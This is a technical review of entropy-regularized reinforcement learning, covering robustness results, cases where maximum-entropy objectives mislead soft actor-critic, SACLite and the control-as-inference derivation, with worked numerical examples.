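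State entropy is harder to use because the algorithm has to estimate it from a sample of episodes. With n episodes, the estimation error shrinks as 1/n^(1/D), where D is the number of state dimensions, while the error in the average return shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes for the return, but 64 times as many for the entropy of a six-dimensional state.

Estimating state entropy from too few episodes can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the algorithm computes it from one episode at a time, the agent scores best by taking a long fixed detour through as many states as possible, which makes it less random. In the pushing task, state entropy no longer clearly beat policy entropy when each estimate used only four episodes. Performance in the original environment barely changed, so a developer who tested only there would not notice the loss of robustness. With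 enough episodes, robustness rose with temperature and then levelled off.

### When the agent prefers the bad state

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, studied tasks where acting randomly greatly reduces reward. Their toy problem has two steps, and each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 receive a reward of 1 and all others receive −20. In the bad state, every action receives −1.

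An ordinary agent goes to the good state, picks an action near zero and earns 1. For the regularized agent, the soft values at temperature 1 are

V(good) = log(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.609

V(bad) = log(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.307

The numbers 0.2, 1.8 and 2 are the widths of the action ranges, which replace the number of actions in the earlier formula. After discounting by 0.99, the values are −0.603 and −0.304, so the agent prefers the bad state. The exact softmax policy goes there 57 percent of the time and has an average return of −0.15, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary agent.

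Soft actor-critic does even worse. Its policy in this test is a single bell-shaped distribution, which cannot be split between two separate good regions, so it settles in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improves the policy in small steps and had no entropy bonus in this test, learns to go to the good state.

The agent prefers the bad state because it allows a range of actions ten times as wide. The wider range adds log 10, or 2.303, in entropy, which is more than the reward gap of 2. Below a temperature of about 0.87 the preference reverses, and at 0.2 the agent chooses the bad state only about once in 2,000 times. Zhang and colleagues prove that at any temperature, some reward for the bad state will mislead the agent. At 0.2, any reward between 0.54 and 1 does this, although the agent then loses much less reward by choosing the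 bad state.

The preference makes sense as protection against worst-case rewards. With a uniform reference policy, the adversary can cut the reward in the narrow range by up to 2.303, to −1.303, whereas the agent can guarantee −1 in the bad state by choosing uniformly. The agent is therefore behaving as the reward theorem describes, but it gives up reward to protect against an error that does not occur in this problem.

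### From the toy problem to any problem

Zhang and colleagues extend the example to a general construction, which they call an entropic bifurcation extension. Start with any problem with continuous actions and choose a state where the agent is to go wrong. Before each state that can follow it, insert a new state with two ranges of actions. One range leads on to the original next state, and the other leads to a dead end. The new state's soft value is

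V = τ log(w₁ exp(Q₁/τ) + w₂ exp(Q₂/τ))

where w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the two ranges, Q₁ is the value of going on and Q₂ is the value of the dead end.

Widening the dead-end range raises the soft value even if going on is always better, and narrowing the other range lowers it. Adjusting the widths and the dead-end reward can give the new states any soft values, making any policy at the chosen state optimal for the regularized agent. A small extra reward for going on keeps the ordinary values unchanged. Repeating this at every state reduces the regularized agent's return to that of the worst policy in the original problem, while an ordinary agent still gets the best return.

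The τ log n/(1 − γ) bound on the loss from regularization doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a finite number of actions n, and a designer can make a continuous action range as wide as they like.

In one dimension, the ranges may have to be very unequal. Suppose going on is worth 5 and has a range of width 1, the dead end is worth 0, and the temperature is 1. To raise the soft value from 5 to 8, the dead end's range must be about 2,800 times as wide as the range for going on. Widths multiply across dimensions, so with four motors, a range about 7.3 times as wide for each motor is enough. A robot may therefore come close to the construction without anyone designing it, if it must set several motors precisely to stay in control but can set them in almost any way once it has lost control.

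### Flying, driving and getting past a wall

Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic and PPO to fly a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, along a straight path. In a simplified version, where the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, soft actor-critic learned quickly. When the agent had to set all four rotor speeds, soft actor-critic always failed and PPO succeeded. Soft actor-critic also did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle and at controlling a four-legged robot, with five seeds per task.

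Soft actor-critic and PPO differ in more than entropy, so Zhang and colleagues isolated its effect by training a second estimate of each action's value without entropy bonuses. When the quadrotor was about to lose the path, this plain estimate was higher for the correcting action, while the soft value was higher for actions that led to failure. They then modified soft actor-critic to use the plain estimate wherever the two differed strongly. The table gives average returns and standard deviations.

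| Task | Temperature 0.2 | Automatic temperature | Plain values where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The improvement is fairly clear for the quadrotor, but for the vehicle it is smaller than the spread between runs. Automatic tuning does not solve the problem, because it sets one temperature for all states and precision matters only in some.

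Soft actor-critic beat PPO on three other tasks, including the hopping robot. In another, a wall stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent earns reward for getting closer. PPO got stuck in front of the wall, but soft actor-critic found the way around it. The entropy bonus helped here because it made the agent explore during training.

The bonus can also push an agent toward extreme actions or away from them, depending on how the entropy is computed. Motors have limits, so software often draws a number from an unlimited range and then forces it within bounds. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) compares PPO agents whose bonus uses the entropy before or after that step. On a task with a simulated dog, averaged over three seeds, the probability of an action within 5 percent of a limit was 46 percent with entropy measured before the step, 5 percent with it measured after, and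 24 percent with no bonus.

### Keeping entropy out of the values

Soft actor-critic rewards randomness in the current state when it updates the policy, and adds the entropy bonuses that the agent will collect later when it estimates values. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, removed the bonuses from the value estimates but kept the entropy term in the policy update. They call the result SACLite.

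In the two-door example at temperature 1, the full method assigns a value of 2.313 to the left door and 2.2 to the right, so it chooses the left door slightly more often. SACLite still randomizes behind the left door but assigns that door only its expected reward, 1.731, so it chooses the right door 62 percent of the time.

Future bonuses do the most harm when the agent can prolong the episode. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the agent loses 0.05 at every step until it reaches the end of a short chain. At temperature 0.2, a uniformly random policy collects an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains by never reaching the end. With the temperature fixed, soft actor-critic hardly made progress over nine seeds, while SACLite learned the task. In a harder task, a two-legged robot trained with soft actor-critic did the splits and stayed on the ground, which prolonged the episode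 and let it keep collecting bonuses.

Across 26 control tasks, SACLite generally matched or beat soft actor-critic. Yu and colleagues then tested robustness in a navigation task modelled on one of Eysenbach and Levine's, where an L-shaped obstacle appears after training. Over 500 episodes with randomly drawn actions, SACLite's average return was 9.68 and soft actor-critic's was 9.46. SACLite also kept most of its return under the worst-case rewards.

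SACLite does not maximize the objective in the reward theorem, because it ignores future entropy. If it is equally robust, the agents' robustness does not come from planning for a worst case over the whole episode. But the comparison includes no agent trained entirely without entropy, so it cannot show how much the remaining entropy term contributes to robustness.

*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) removes entropy from both places. Its variants of the algorithm still performed well on Atari games after 10 million steps. Without an entropy bonus, their policies stayed more random when each update took ten optimization steps instead of one. These results weaken the case that good exploration requires an explicit entropy term, but they concern scores on the original games, not robustness.

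### Switching the randomness off

Many developers train a stochastic policy and then use only its most probable or average action. In the two-action example, always taking the most probable action raises the expected reward from 1.731 to 2 but lowers the worst-case guarantee from 1.620 to 1.307. The reward theorem's guarantee covers the stochastic policy, so it cannot explain any robustness that remains once the policy is made deterministic.

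Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the effect of switching off random action selection on ProcGen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. For each of eight games, Keshari trained six PPO agents with a small entropy bonus on 200 levels and evaluated them on 100 new ones. Each agent played both by sampling actions from the policy and by always taking the most probable action.

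| Game | Uniformly random play | Policy's random draws | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, removing the randomness reduced one agent's score from five times the random-play score to below it. In Fruitbot, it raised the scores of all six agents. One possible reason for the losses is that several buttons have the same effect in these games, so the most probable button may not produce the most probable move. Keshari corrected for this, but the scores in Miner, Heist and Coinrun did not recover. Keshari also suggests that a deterministic agent repeats a failing path where a random one would eventually get through, but the study does not isolate that effect.

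These agents had short training runs, and many of their policies were still quite random. After longer training, a policy often strongly favours one action, which makes the two ways of playing nearly the same. They were already nearly the same in Starpilot, where the policies had the lowest entropy.

Fields differ in whether they draw actions at random during evaluation. Keshari examined the published code of twelve ProcGen projects, eleven of which test agents on new levels. All eleven draw actions at random for the type of agent in question, nine of them without explicitly setting this in the evaluation code.

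For continuous actions, one can sometimes bound in advance how much removing the randomness changes the return. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes that the return changes by at most a constant L times the change in the policy's parameters. If the randomness consists of noise on those parameters, removing it changes the average return by at most L times the average size of the noise. The assumption is reasonable for a robot whose performance changes gradually with the parameters, but it fails where a tiny change in them determines whether the robot passes an obstacle or gets stuck behind it.

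### Hedging, exploration or smoother training

Switching off the agent's randomness after training can help distinguish between explanations of the robustness gains. If the agent is hedging, the gains should disappear. If entropy helped the agent find a better solution during training, or made training smoother, at least some of the gains should remain.

The peg and blocked-puck experiments fit the hedging explanation best, because the agents visibly used several routes and the disturbance targeted the usual one. But adding noise after training does not reproduce the result. In their version of the navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine added noise to the actions of a deterministic agent, which could then get around the new obstacle but also strayed into areas with a large penalty. The maximum-entropy agent had learned to act precisely near those areas and more randomly elsewhere.

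In the pushing task, Ashlag and colleagues took agents trained with both policy-entropy and state-entropy bonuses and trained them for another 2 million steps with only the state-entropy bonus. Policy entropy dropped sharply, but robustness stayed about the same. Agents trained from the start without the policy-entropy bonus learned unreliably. In this task, the policy-entropy bonus therefore seems to have mattered mainly for stable training, although the state-entropy bonus still encouraged varied routes.

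Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested the smoother-training explanation more directly. They trained ten PPO agents at each of five temperatures to control chaotic systems, then added noise to the agents' observations. Agents trained with entropy regularization were more robust to the noise. Their robustness was related to properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights and its flatness (how little its behaviour changes when the weights change slightly). These are properties of the part of the network that computes the average action, so any benefit from them could remain without randomness.

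However, one of their measures of flatness automatically favours random policies. It uses Fisher information, which for a Gaussian policy is inversely proportional to the variance of the actions. Doubling the standard deviation cuts the measure to a quarter, even if the average action in every state stays the same. A link between this measure and robustness could therefore reflect either a smoother network or a noisier policy.

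A direct test would train agents with and without an entropy bonus, then evaluate each in the same altered environments, both with and without random action selection. Keshari's study covers half of these conditions, since all of its agents trained with a bonus. In that study, randomness at evaluation is essential in Miner but harmful in Fruitbot. Whether randomness helps may well depend on whether getting stuck hurts performance in a task more than a careless move does.

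## How an entropy term arises when control is written as inference

The inference argument, which involves no adversary, starts by inferring which actions an agent probably took, given that it succeeded. The result is a random policy, and the objective that this policy maximizes includes an entropy term.

### A model of success

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Besides the dynamics, the model has a prior, ρ(a|s), which gives the probability of each action before anyone knows how the episode went. The prior has the same role as the reference policy in the KL penalty, and most authors make it uniform.

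So far the model describes an agent that acts at random and has no goal. Levine adds the goal through an optimality variable, an invented yes-or-no variable at each step. Its probability of being "yes" grows exponentially with the reward:

P(yes | s, a) = exp((r(s,a) − r_max)/τ)

Subtracting r_max, the largest possible reward, keeps the probability at or below 1. If all episodes have the same length, this constant doesn't affect the results, so the formulas below omit it.

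In the two-action example, with rewards of 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, action 1 always succeeds and action 2 succeeds with probability exp(−1), or 0.368. Suppose 1,000 agents choose by coin toss and split evenly between the actions. All 500 that take action 1 succeed, as do about 184 of those that take action 2. Of the 684 successful agents, 73.1 percent took action 1, which matches the softmax probability of that action.

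Over many steps, the calculation conditions on every optimality variable being "yes". The result is the posterior, the probability of each trajectory given that the agent succeeded throughout:

P(trajectory | all yes) ∝ p(s₁) × Π ρ(a|s) p(s′|s,a) × exp(total reward/τ)

Each trajectory gets the probability it would have under random behaviour, multiplied by the exponential of its total reward.

In the two-door example, with rewards of 2 and 1 on the left and 2.2 on the right, a uniform prior in each state gives the right door a probability of 1/2 and each left route 1/4. Multiplying these probabilities by exp(2.2), exp(2) and exp(1) respectively and rescaling gives the right door a probability of 0.64, as in the KL-penalty form. Plain entropy gave it 0.47, which corresponds to a prior that makes all three routes equally likely and therefore goes left two-thirds of the time before rewards are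 taken into account.

### Working backward from the last step

There are soon too many trajectories to list, so a standard algorithm works backward from the end of the episode instead. Engineers use the same method to estimate hidden quantities, such as an aircraft's position, from a series of measurements. Here the optimality variables replace the measurements, and all are set to "yes".

The algorithm computes two numbers, which Levine calls backward messages. β(s,a) is the probability that every step from now on is a success, given the present state and action. β(s) is the same probability before the agent has chosen an action:

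β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/τ) × Σ p(s′|s,a) β(s′)

β(s) = Σ ρ(a|s) β(s,a)

Because the formulas omit r_max, the messages are only proportional to probabilities and can exceed 1. After the last step there is nothing left to go wrong, so the final β(s′) is 1. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

π(a|s) = ρ(a|s) β(s,a)/β(s)

Behind the left door, β is the average of 7.389 and 2.718, or 5.054. Behind the right door, it is exp(2.2), or 9.025. At the start, it is the average of these two values, or 7.039. The probability of going right is half of 9.025 divided by 7.039, which is again 0.64.

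Taking logarithms turns these messages into values. With Q(s,a) = τ log β(s,a) and V(s) = τ log β(s), the second formula becomes

V(s) = τ log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

This is the soft value in its penalty form. It gives 1.620 for the left door and 1.951 for the start, the same values as in the game against an adversary who alters rewards. A soft value is therefore the logarithm of a probability of success. Levine points out that a non-uniform prior adds nothing essential, because one can use a uniform prior and add τ log ρ(a|s) to each reward instead.

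### Deterministic dynamics

If each action leads to one certain next state, the sum over next states has a single term, and the first formula becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

This and the formula for V together form the soft Bellman equation. The posterior policy is then exactly the maximum-entropy policy, or its KL-penalized version if the prior is not uniform.

The entropy itself becomes visible when one uses the KL divergence to measure how far the trajectories of some policy π are from the posterior. With deterministic dynamics, a trajectory's probability under π is just the product of its action probabilities, so

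KL = constant − average of Σ [r/τ + log ρ(a|s) − log π(a|s)]

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing reward plus τ times entropy, apart from the prior's contribution. No policy does better than the posterior, because the posterior makes the divergence zero.

### A safe action and a gamble

The equivalence fails when the dynamics are random. Suppose a safe action pays 1. A gamble leads to a state that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and to a state that pays nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.6. At temperature 1, the messages are

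safe action: exp(1) = 2.718

gamble: 0.2 × exp(3) + 0.8 × exp(0) = 4.817

With a uniform prior, exact inference gives the gamble a probability of 4.817/7.535, or 0.64. The maximum-entropy policy depends on the average rewards, 0.6 for the gamble and 1 for playing safe, and gives the gamble a probability of 0.40. An agent that follows the exact posterior earns 0.74 on average, compared with 0.84 for the maximum-entropy agent and 1 for an agent that always plays safe.

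Counting agents again shows what went wrong. Suppose 10,000 agents choose by tossing a coin, and r_max is now 3. Of the 5,000 that play safe, a fraction exp(−2) succeed, or about 677. Of the 5,000 that gamble, 1,000 win, and all of those succeed. The other 4,000 lose, but about 199 of them succeed too. So 1,199 of the 1,876 successful agents, or 64 percent, gambled.

Of those 1,199 gamblers, 83 percent won. Conditioning on success increases the probability of both good choices and good luck, so the posterior contains a belief about the dynamics as well as a policy. That belief is wrong for anyone about to gamble, who still has only a 20 percent chance of winning. An agent that used the posterior to predict its own earnings would expect 1.96.

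Lowering the temperature makes this worse, although in a deterministic problem it would bring the policy closer to the one with the highest return.

| Temperature | Exact inference: probability of gambling | Exact inference: believed chance of winning | Maximum entropy: probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 99% | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 83% | 0.401 |
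| 2 | 0.507 | 53% | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.492 | 25% | 0.490 |

As the temperature falls, the choice under exact inference depends more on the best possible outcome and less on its probability. At temperature 0.1, an agent using exact inference would still gamble 99.8 percent of the time if the chance of winning were one in a million.

Discounting can cause the same trouble. Levine describes a discount factor of 0.9 as a 10 percent chance, at each step, of moving to a final state where nothing more happens, so any discounted problem has random transitions. If the next state is worth 3, conditioning on success raises the believed chance of continuing from 90 percent to 99.4 percent. If the next state is worth −3, the chance falls to 31 percent, as though the episode were likely to end before the loss. To avoid this, one has to apply the discount directly to the value of the next state, as the ordinary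 Bellman equation does.

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) call this problem optimistic inference and describe it as a known challenge for planning methods based on inference.

### Helpful dynamics and hostile dynamics

With random dynamics, the backward calculation replaces the average value of the next state with τ log E[exp(V/τ)], which can be written as a choice of more favourable odds:

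τ log E_p[exp(V/τ)] = max over q of { E_q[V] − τ KL(q ‖ p) }

This is the identity behind risk-sensitive control with the signs reversed. A helper, instead of an adversary, changes the true odds p to better odds q, with a penalty of τ for each nat of KL divergence. For the gamble, the helper raises the chance of winning from 20 to 83 percent. The expected payment rises to 2.502, and subtracting the penalty of 0.930 gives the gamble a value of 1.572.

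At the same price, an adversary would cut the chance of winning to about 1 percent.

| Who sets the odds | Chance of winning | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helper (exact inference) | 83% | 1.572 | 0.64 |
| Nobody (maximum entropy) | 20% | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| An adversary | 1.2% | 0.211 | 0.31 |

The earlier controller that keeps a quantity x near zero shows the same contrast. Exact inference at temperature 4 adjusts by only −2x/5 on average, compared with −x/2 in the ordinary case and −2x/3 against an adversary, because it assumes the noise will move x part of the way toward zero.

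For some time it was unclear what objective the exact posterior policy maximizes when the dynamics are random. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, answered this by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergences, a family that includes it. Their policies minimize

(1/η) log E[exp(η × Σ (cost + log π(a|s)))]

where cost is negative reward, the temperature is 1 and η sets the attitude to risk. For small η, this is close to the average of the sum plus η/2 times its variance. A positive η therefore penalizes variance, and a negative η rewards it. As η goes to zero, the objective becomes the maximum-entropy one. As it falls to −1, the policy approaches the exact posterior, so exact inference is a form of risk-seeking. The adversary's row in the table corresponds to η = 1. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and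 Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) extends the result to systems that change continuously.

Ito and Kashima also prove that with deterministic dynamics, every value of η gives the same policy. In the two-action example, reward minus log π(a|s) is 2 + 0.313 for the first action and 1 + 1.313 for the second, so it is 2.313 either way. Because this quantity has no variance, being risk-averse or risk-seeking does not change the agent's policy. The reward alone still varies between 1 and 2, so the result does not show that a maximum-entropy agent receives a steady reward.

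### Agents that can shape the dynamics

Someone placing a bet cannot change the odds, so it is unrealistic to calculate as if the odds will shift in the bettor's favor. Exact inference gives the right answer for an agent that can change the odds and is penalized for doing so. Much of the early work on control as inference concerned such agents.

The work grew out of Rudolf Kalman's 1960 discovery that the equations for steering a linear system with quadratic costs match those for estimating its state from noisy measurements. For decades, the match was hard to extend to other systems. Emanuel Todorov, in *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), traced the difficulty to the quantities that Kalman had paired. Todorov instead paired the exponential of minus the future cost with the probability of the future measurements, which is the backward message. Control problems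 are the broader class, since only some of them have a matching estimation problem. In those that do, the cost at each step is a state cost plus the KL divergence between the dynamics that the agent brings about and the passive dynamics, which describe how the system behaves if left alone.

*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) lets the agent choose the probabilities of the next state directly. In one example, heads costs 1, tails costs nothing, and the passive dynamics are a fair coin. The agent could make the coin always land tails, but departing that far from the passive dynamics would cost log 2, or 0.693. Its best choice is to reduce the chance of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.380. The softmax agent takes its worse action with the same probability, because the two outcomes again differ by 1. Todorov's agent cannot make a transition that is impossible under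 the passive dynamics, so it cannot jump straight to its goal.

The attraction was speed. Write z(s) for the exponential of minus the future cost. The Bellman equation then becomes

z(s) = exp(−cost(s)) × Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

which is linear in z and needs no search over actions. Todorov used it to find shortest paths in a map of 190,914 internet routers. The method ran about five times faster than ordinary dynamic programming, and rounding its answers down recovered the exact path lengths.

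In *Linear Theory for Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, Kappen (2005) had already found a linear equation for systems that move continuously under noise. The agent pushes the system through the same channels as the noise, and a push costs less where the noise is stronger. If the noise has variance 1 per unit of time, a steady push of size 1 costs 0.5 per unit of time. If the variance is 4, the same push costs 0.125, because it is harder to distinguish from the noise. The solution is a path integral, which one can estimate by simulating the system many times without control and averaging the exponential of minus each path's cost.

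Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that both kinds of problem amount to minimizing a single KL divergence over whole trajectories. In one test, an agent must move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The solution moves the first block left or right with equal probability, since both directions work equally well. They note that many control problems fall outside this class, including those where the agent's control over the dynamics has a fixed form that does not fit the KL cost.

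A September 2026 review, *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* by Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, connects this work to physics. One of its examples is the Brownian bridge, a particle that drifts at random but is known to reach a certain point at time 1. Among all random paths, those that end there look as if a force had pulled them in. If the particle is one unit away at the halfway point, it appears to drift toward the target at a speed of 2, since it has half the time left. This apparent pull comes entirely from selecting the paths that arrived. To make the particle arrive, an engineer would have to supply that pull as a real force, which takes energy.

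Blumenthal and colleagues also explain why KL divergence is a natural penalty. By Sanov's theorem, the chance that N independent samples from a distribution p look like samples from q falls roughly as exp(−N × KL(q ‖ p)). For the gamble, the divergence between 83 and 20 percent is 0.930 nats, so the chance of winning about 83 of 100 gambles is around exp(−93), or one in 10⁴⁰. The penalty measures how improbable the good luck is, and an agent that cannot influence the odds cannot make it more likely.

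### Holding the dynamics fixed

For an agent that controls only its actions, the usual fix is variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Here the family is the set of trajectory distributions that the agent can produce by following some policy π under the true dynamics.

The derivation starts from the logarithm of the probability that every optimality variable is "yes". Let p be the probability of a trajectory under the prior and the true dynamics, let q be its probability under the approximation, and let R be its total reward:

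log P(all yes) = log Σ p × exp(R/τ)

Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

= log Σ q × [p × exp(R/τ)/q]

The sum is now an average over q. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

≥ Σ q × log[p × exp(R/τ)/q]

This last expression is the evidence lower bound. It holds for every q that produces only trajectories that are possible under p. The next step uses the restriction to true dynamics. Written out as products over the steps, p contains ρ(a|s) × p(s′|s,a) and q contains π(a|s) × p(s′|s,a). The dynamics are the same in both, so they cancel in the ratio p/q. That leaves

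log P(all yes) ≥ E[Σ (r/τ + log ρ(a|s) − log π(a|s))]

where the average is over the trajectories that π produces. The reward comes from the optimality variables. The term −log π(a|s) comes from q in the denominator, and its average is the entropy of the policy. It enters because comparing two distributions over trajectories means comparing the probabilities they give to the agent's own actions. With a uniform prior over n actions, log ρ(a|s) is the constant −log n, and multiplying the rest by τ gives expected reward plus τ times entropy.

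If q could also alter the dynamics, the bound would contain a further term, minus the KL divergence between the altered dynamics and the true ones. The best q would then be the exact posterior, with its 83 percent chance of winning. The bound would penalize unusual actions and unusual luck with equal weight. Restricting q to the true dynamics prevents it from raising the probability of lucky transitions.

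With the dynamics held fixed, the value of an action uses the plain average over next states:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

The gamble is now worth 0.6, and the agent takes it with probability 0.40. Under the true odds, this policy achieves a bound of 0.820, compared with 0.705 for a policy that gambles with probability 0.64. The exact value of log P(all yes) is 1.327. No policy can close the gap of 0.507, because that would require winning more often than the true odds allow. A deterministic problem has no such gap.

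People usually accept a variational approximation because the exact answer is too hard to compute. In this example, the exact answer took two lines of arithmetic, but the approximation gives the better policy. Levine calls the fixed-dynamics procedure "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the ordinary rules of probabilistic models, then shows that it is a case of variational inference. The dynamics are held fixed because the agent cannot control them, a fact that the model of success does not contain.

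The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The bound minimizes the divergence from q to the posterior. Minimizing the divergence from the posterior to q would bring back the 0.64 probability of gambling, even with the dynamics held fixed, because the policy would copy the actions of successful agents. Some learning methods do something similar, training a policy to imitate past actions, with more weight on those that led to high returns. Levine warns that such methods cannot properly handle risk. In the example of the 10,000 agents, a learner that imitated the 1,876 successes would gamble 64 percent of the time, however many agents it watched.

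*What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (2012) credits the idea of replacing reward with an invented variable to Cooper and Shachter, whose work dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Toussaint (2009) adapted a method of approximate inference to planning with such models. Ziebart reached the entropy-regularized objective by another route in a 2010 thesis on maximum causal entropy, while trying to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Ziebart's model has no optimality variables, but Levine notes that the method is equivalent to variational inference with fixed dynamics. Nuijten and colleagues describe how Rawlik and colleagues (2012) derived the Bellman equation for random systems from variational inference. Levine's tutorial put these approaches into a common notation and linked them to new algorithms such as soft actor-critic, in which one neural network learns the backward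 messages and another learns the policy.

The control-as-inference view is now standard. The 2026 review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses it to relate several families of algorithms. In this view, reward acts as evidence, and the regularizer measures how far the policy moves from the prior.

### Separating the entropy from the optimism

Exact inference differs from ordinary planning in that it randomizes and is optimistic. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can remove either feature without the other. In the paper, each kind of inference maximizes the same average score plus an entropy term, and the kinds differ only in which entropies that term includes. The calculation in this section, which the paper calls marginal inference, includes the joint entropy of the action and the next state. Planning includes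 only the entropy of the next state given the action, so the two differ by the policy entropy.

Dropping that term makes the policy deterministic but still optimistic. At temperature 1, the agent compares 4.817 with 2.718 and always gambles. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues remove the optimism with a separate risk parameter. In the limit where this parameter goes to zero, their method maximizes ordinary expected reward.

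| Probability of gambling | Policy entropy counted | Policy entropy left out |
|---|---|---|
| Odds tilted toward success | 0.64 | 1 |
| True odds | 0.40 | 0 |

Researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations, and the choice matters most when the dynamics are very random. Some methods find the single best trajectory, and others find the best fixed list of actions. Both agree with planning when the dynamics are deterministic, but a fixed list cannot react to random outcomes. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a problem in which the agent can give up reward to reduce its need to react. Under their planning method, the agent declined this trade and earned 1, while under a strong competitor based on fixed lists, it made the trade and earned 0.33. On 5,000 small random problems, their approximate method did best when the dynamics were highly random,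 and exact versions of the simpler calculations did better when randomness was low.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the optimism in another way, by inferring the whole policy. It gives each deterministic policy a probability that grows exponentially with its expected return. Because it averages over luck before taking the exponential, a lucky outcome cannot dominate. In the gamble, the two deterministic policies have expected returns of 0.6 and 1, and at temperature 1 the agent gambles with probability 0.40, just as the maximum-entropy agent does. This method has no optimality variables along the trajectory and no entropy term. The randomness represents uncertainty about what the agent prefers, and it shrinks as the rewards grow.

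## Which premises of the inference argument produce the entropy term

The inference argument assumes that the probability of success is the exponential of the reward, that every action is equally likely beforehand, that the unknown quantities are the agent's actions, and that the agent samples its actions from their distribution conditioned on success. Changing these assumptions one at a time shows that the exponential and the uniform prior affect how random the agent is and which actions it favors. The entropy term itself comes from treating the actions as unknowns and sampling them from the conditional distribution.

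### Reward as the logarithm of a probability

Levine admits that the exponential may "at first seem like a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it on the grounds that it gives a simple posterior. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) suggests that people accepted the exponential because it is mathematically convenient.

A better defence of the exponential is that adding the same amount to every reward should not change what an agent does in episodes of fixed length, and no other smooth increasing function guarantees this. If the probability of success were proportional to the reward instead, then with rewards of 2 and 1, action 1 would succeed twice as often, so two-thirds of the successful agents would have taken it. Adding 100 to both rewards would reduce that share to 50.2 percent.

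In the proportional version, the agent maximizes the expected logarithm of the reward plus the policy entropy, and its best policy is the 67/33 split. The entropy term therefore doesn't come from the exponential, which only ensures that the reward itself, rather than some function of it, is added to the entropy.

This defence does not fix the temperature. If the rewards of 2 and 1 are in dollars, an agent at temperature 1 takes the better action 73 percent of the time. In cents, the rewards become 200 and 100, and the agent almost never takes the worse action at the same temperature. An agent that only maximises expected reward would behave the same way in either unit. With the entropy term, the scale of the rewards affects behaviour, so someone has to specify it.

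The success variable can be taken literally, as winning a game in which action 1 always wins and action 2 wins 36.8 percent of the time. The first assumption then holds exactly, because the reward is the logarithm of the chance of winning, up to a constant, and the temperature is 1. But a softmax agent wins this game only 83 percent of the time, while an agent that always takes action 1 wins every time. Conditioning on success gives how often winners took each action, which is not the policy most likely to win.

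Levine also shows that the optimality variables are unnecessary. Attaching a weight of exp(reward) directly to each state and action, as Ziebart did, gives the same result in every calculation. That version has no success event, so no fact about the world could make the exponential right or wrong.

If success is instead all-or-nothing, so that a reward of 2 counts as success and anything less as failure, every successful agent took action 1. If several actions succeed, the posterior spreads over them, and the agent loses nothing by choosing among them at random. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues point out that conditioning on success produces optimal choices in deterministic problems of this kind.

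### The prior over actions

If the prior is not uniform, the entropy bonus becomes a KL penalty for deviating from the prior. If the prior gives action 2 a probability of 0.9, the softmax agent's probability of taking action 1, the better action, falls from 0.73 to 0.23. If the prior instead gives action 1 a probability of 0.99, the agent's probability of taking it rises to 0.996, and almost no randomness remains. The inference argument therefore implies that an agent will stay close to its prior, which means high entropy only if the prior has high entropy.

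A uniform prior depends on how the actions are listed, so it is not neutral. Suppose a game controller has one button for action 1 and two for action 2. A prior that is uniform over the three buttons gives action 1 a posterior probability of 0.58, while a prior that is uniform over the two effects gives it 0.73. Continuous actions have no natural list. If a driver can cover 100 kilometres at any speed from 50 to 100 kilometres per hour, the probability of going faster than 75 is one half under a uniform prior over speeds and one third under a uniform prior over travel times.

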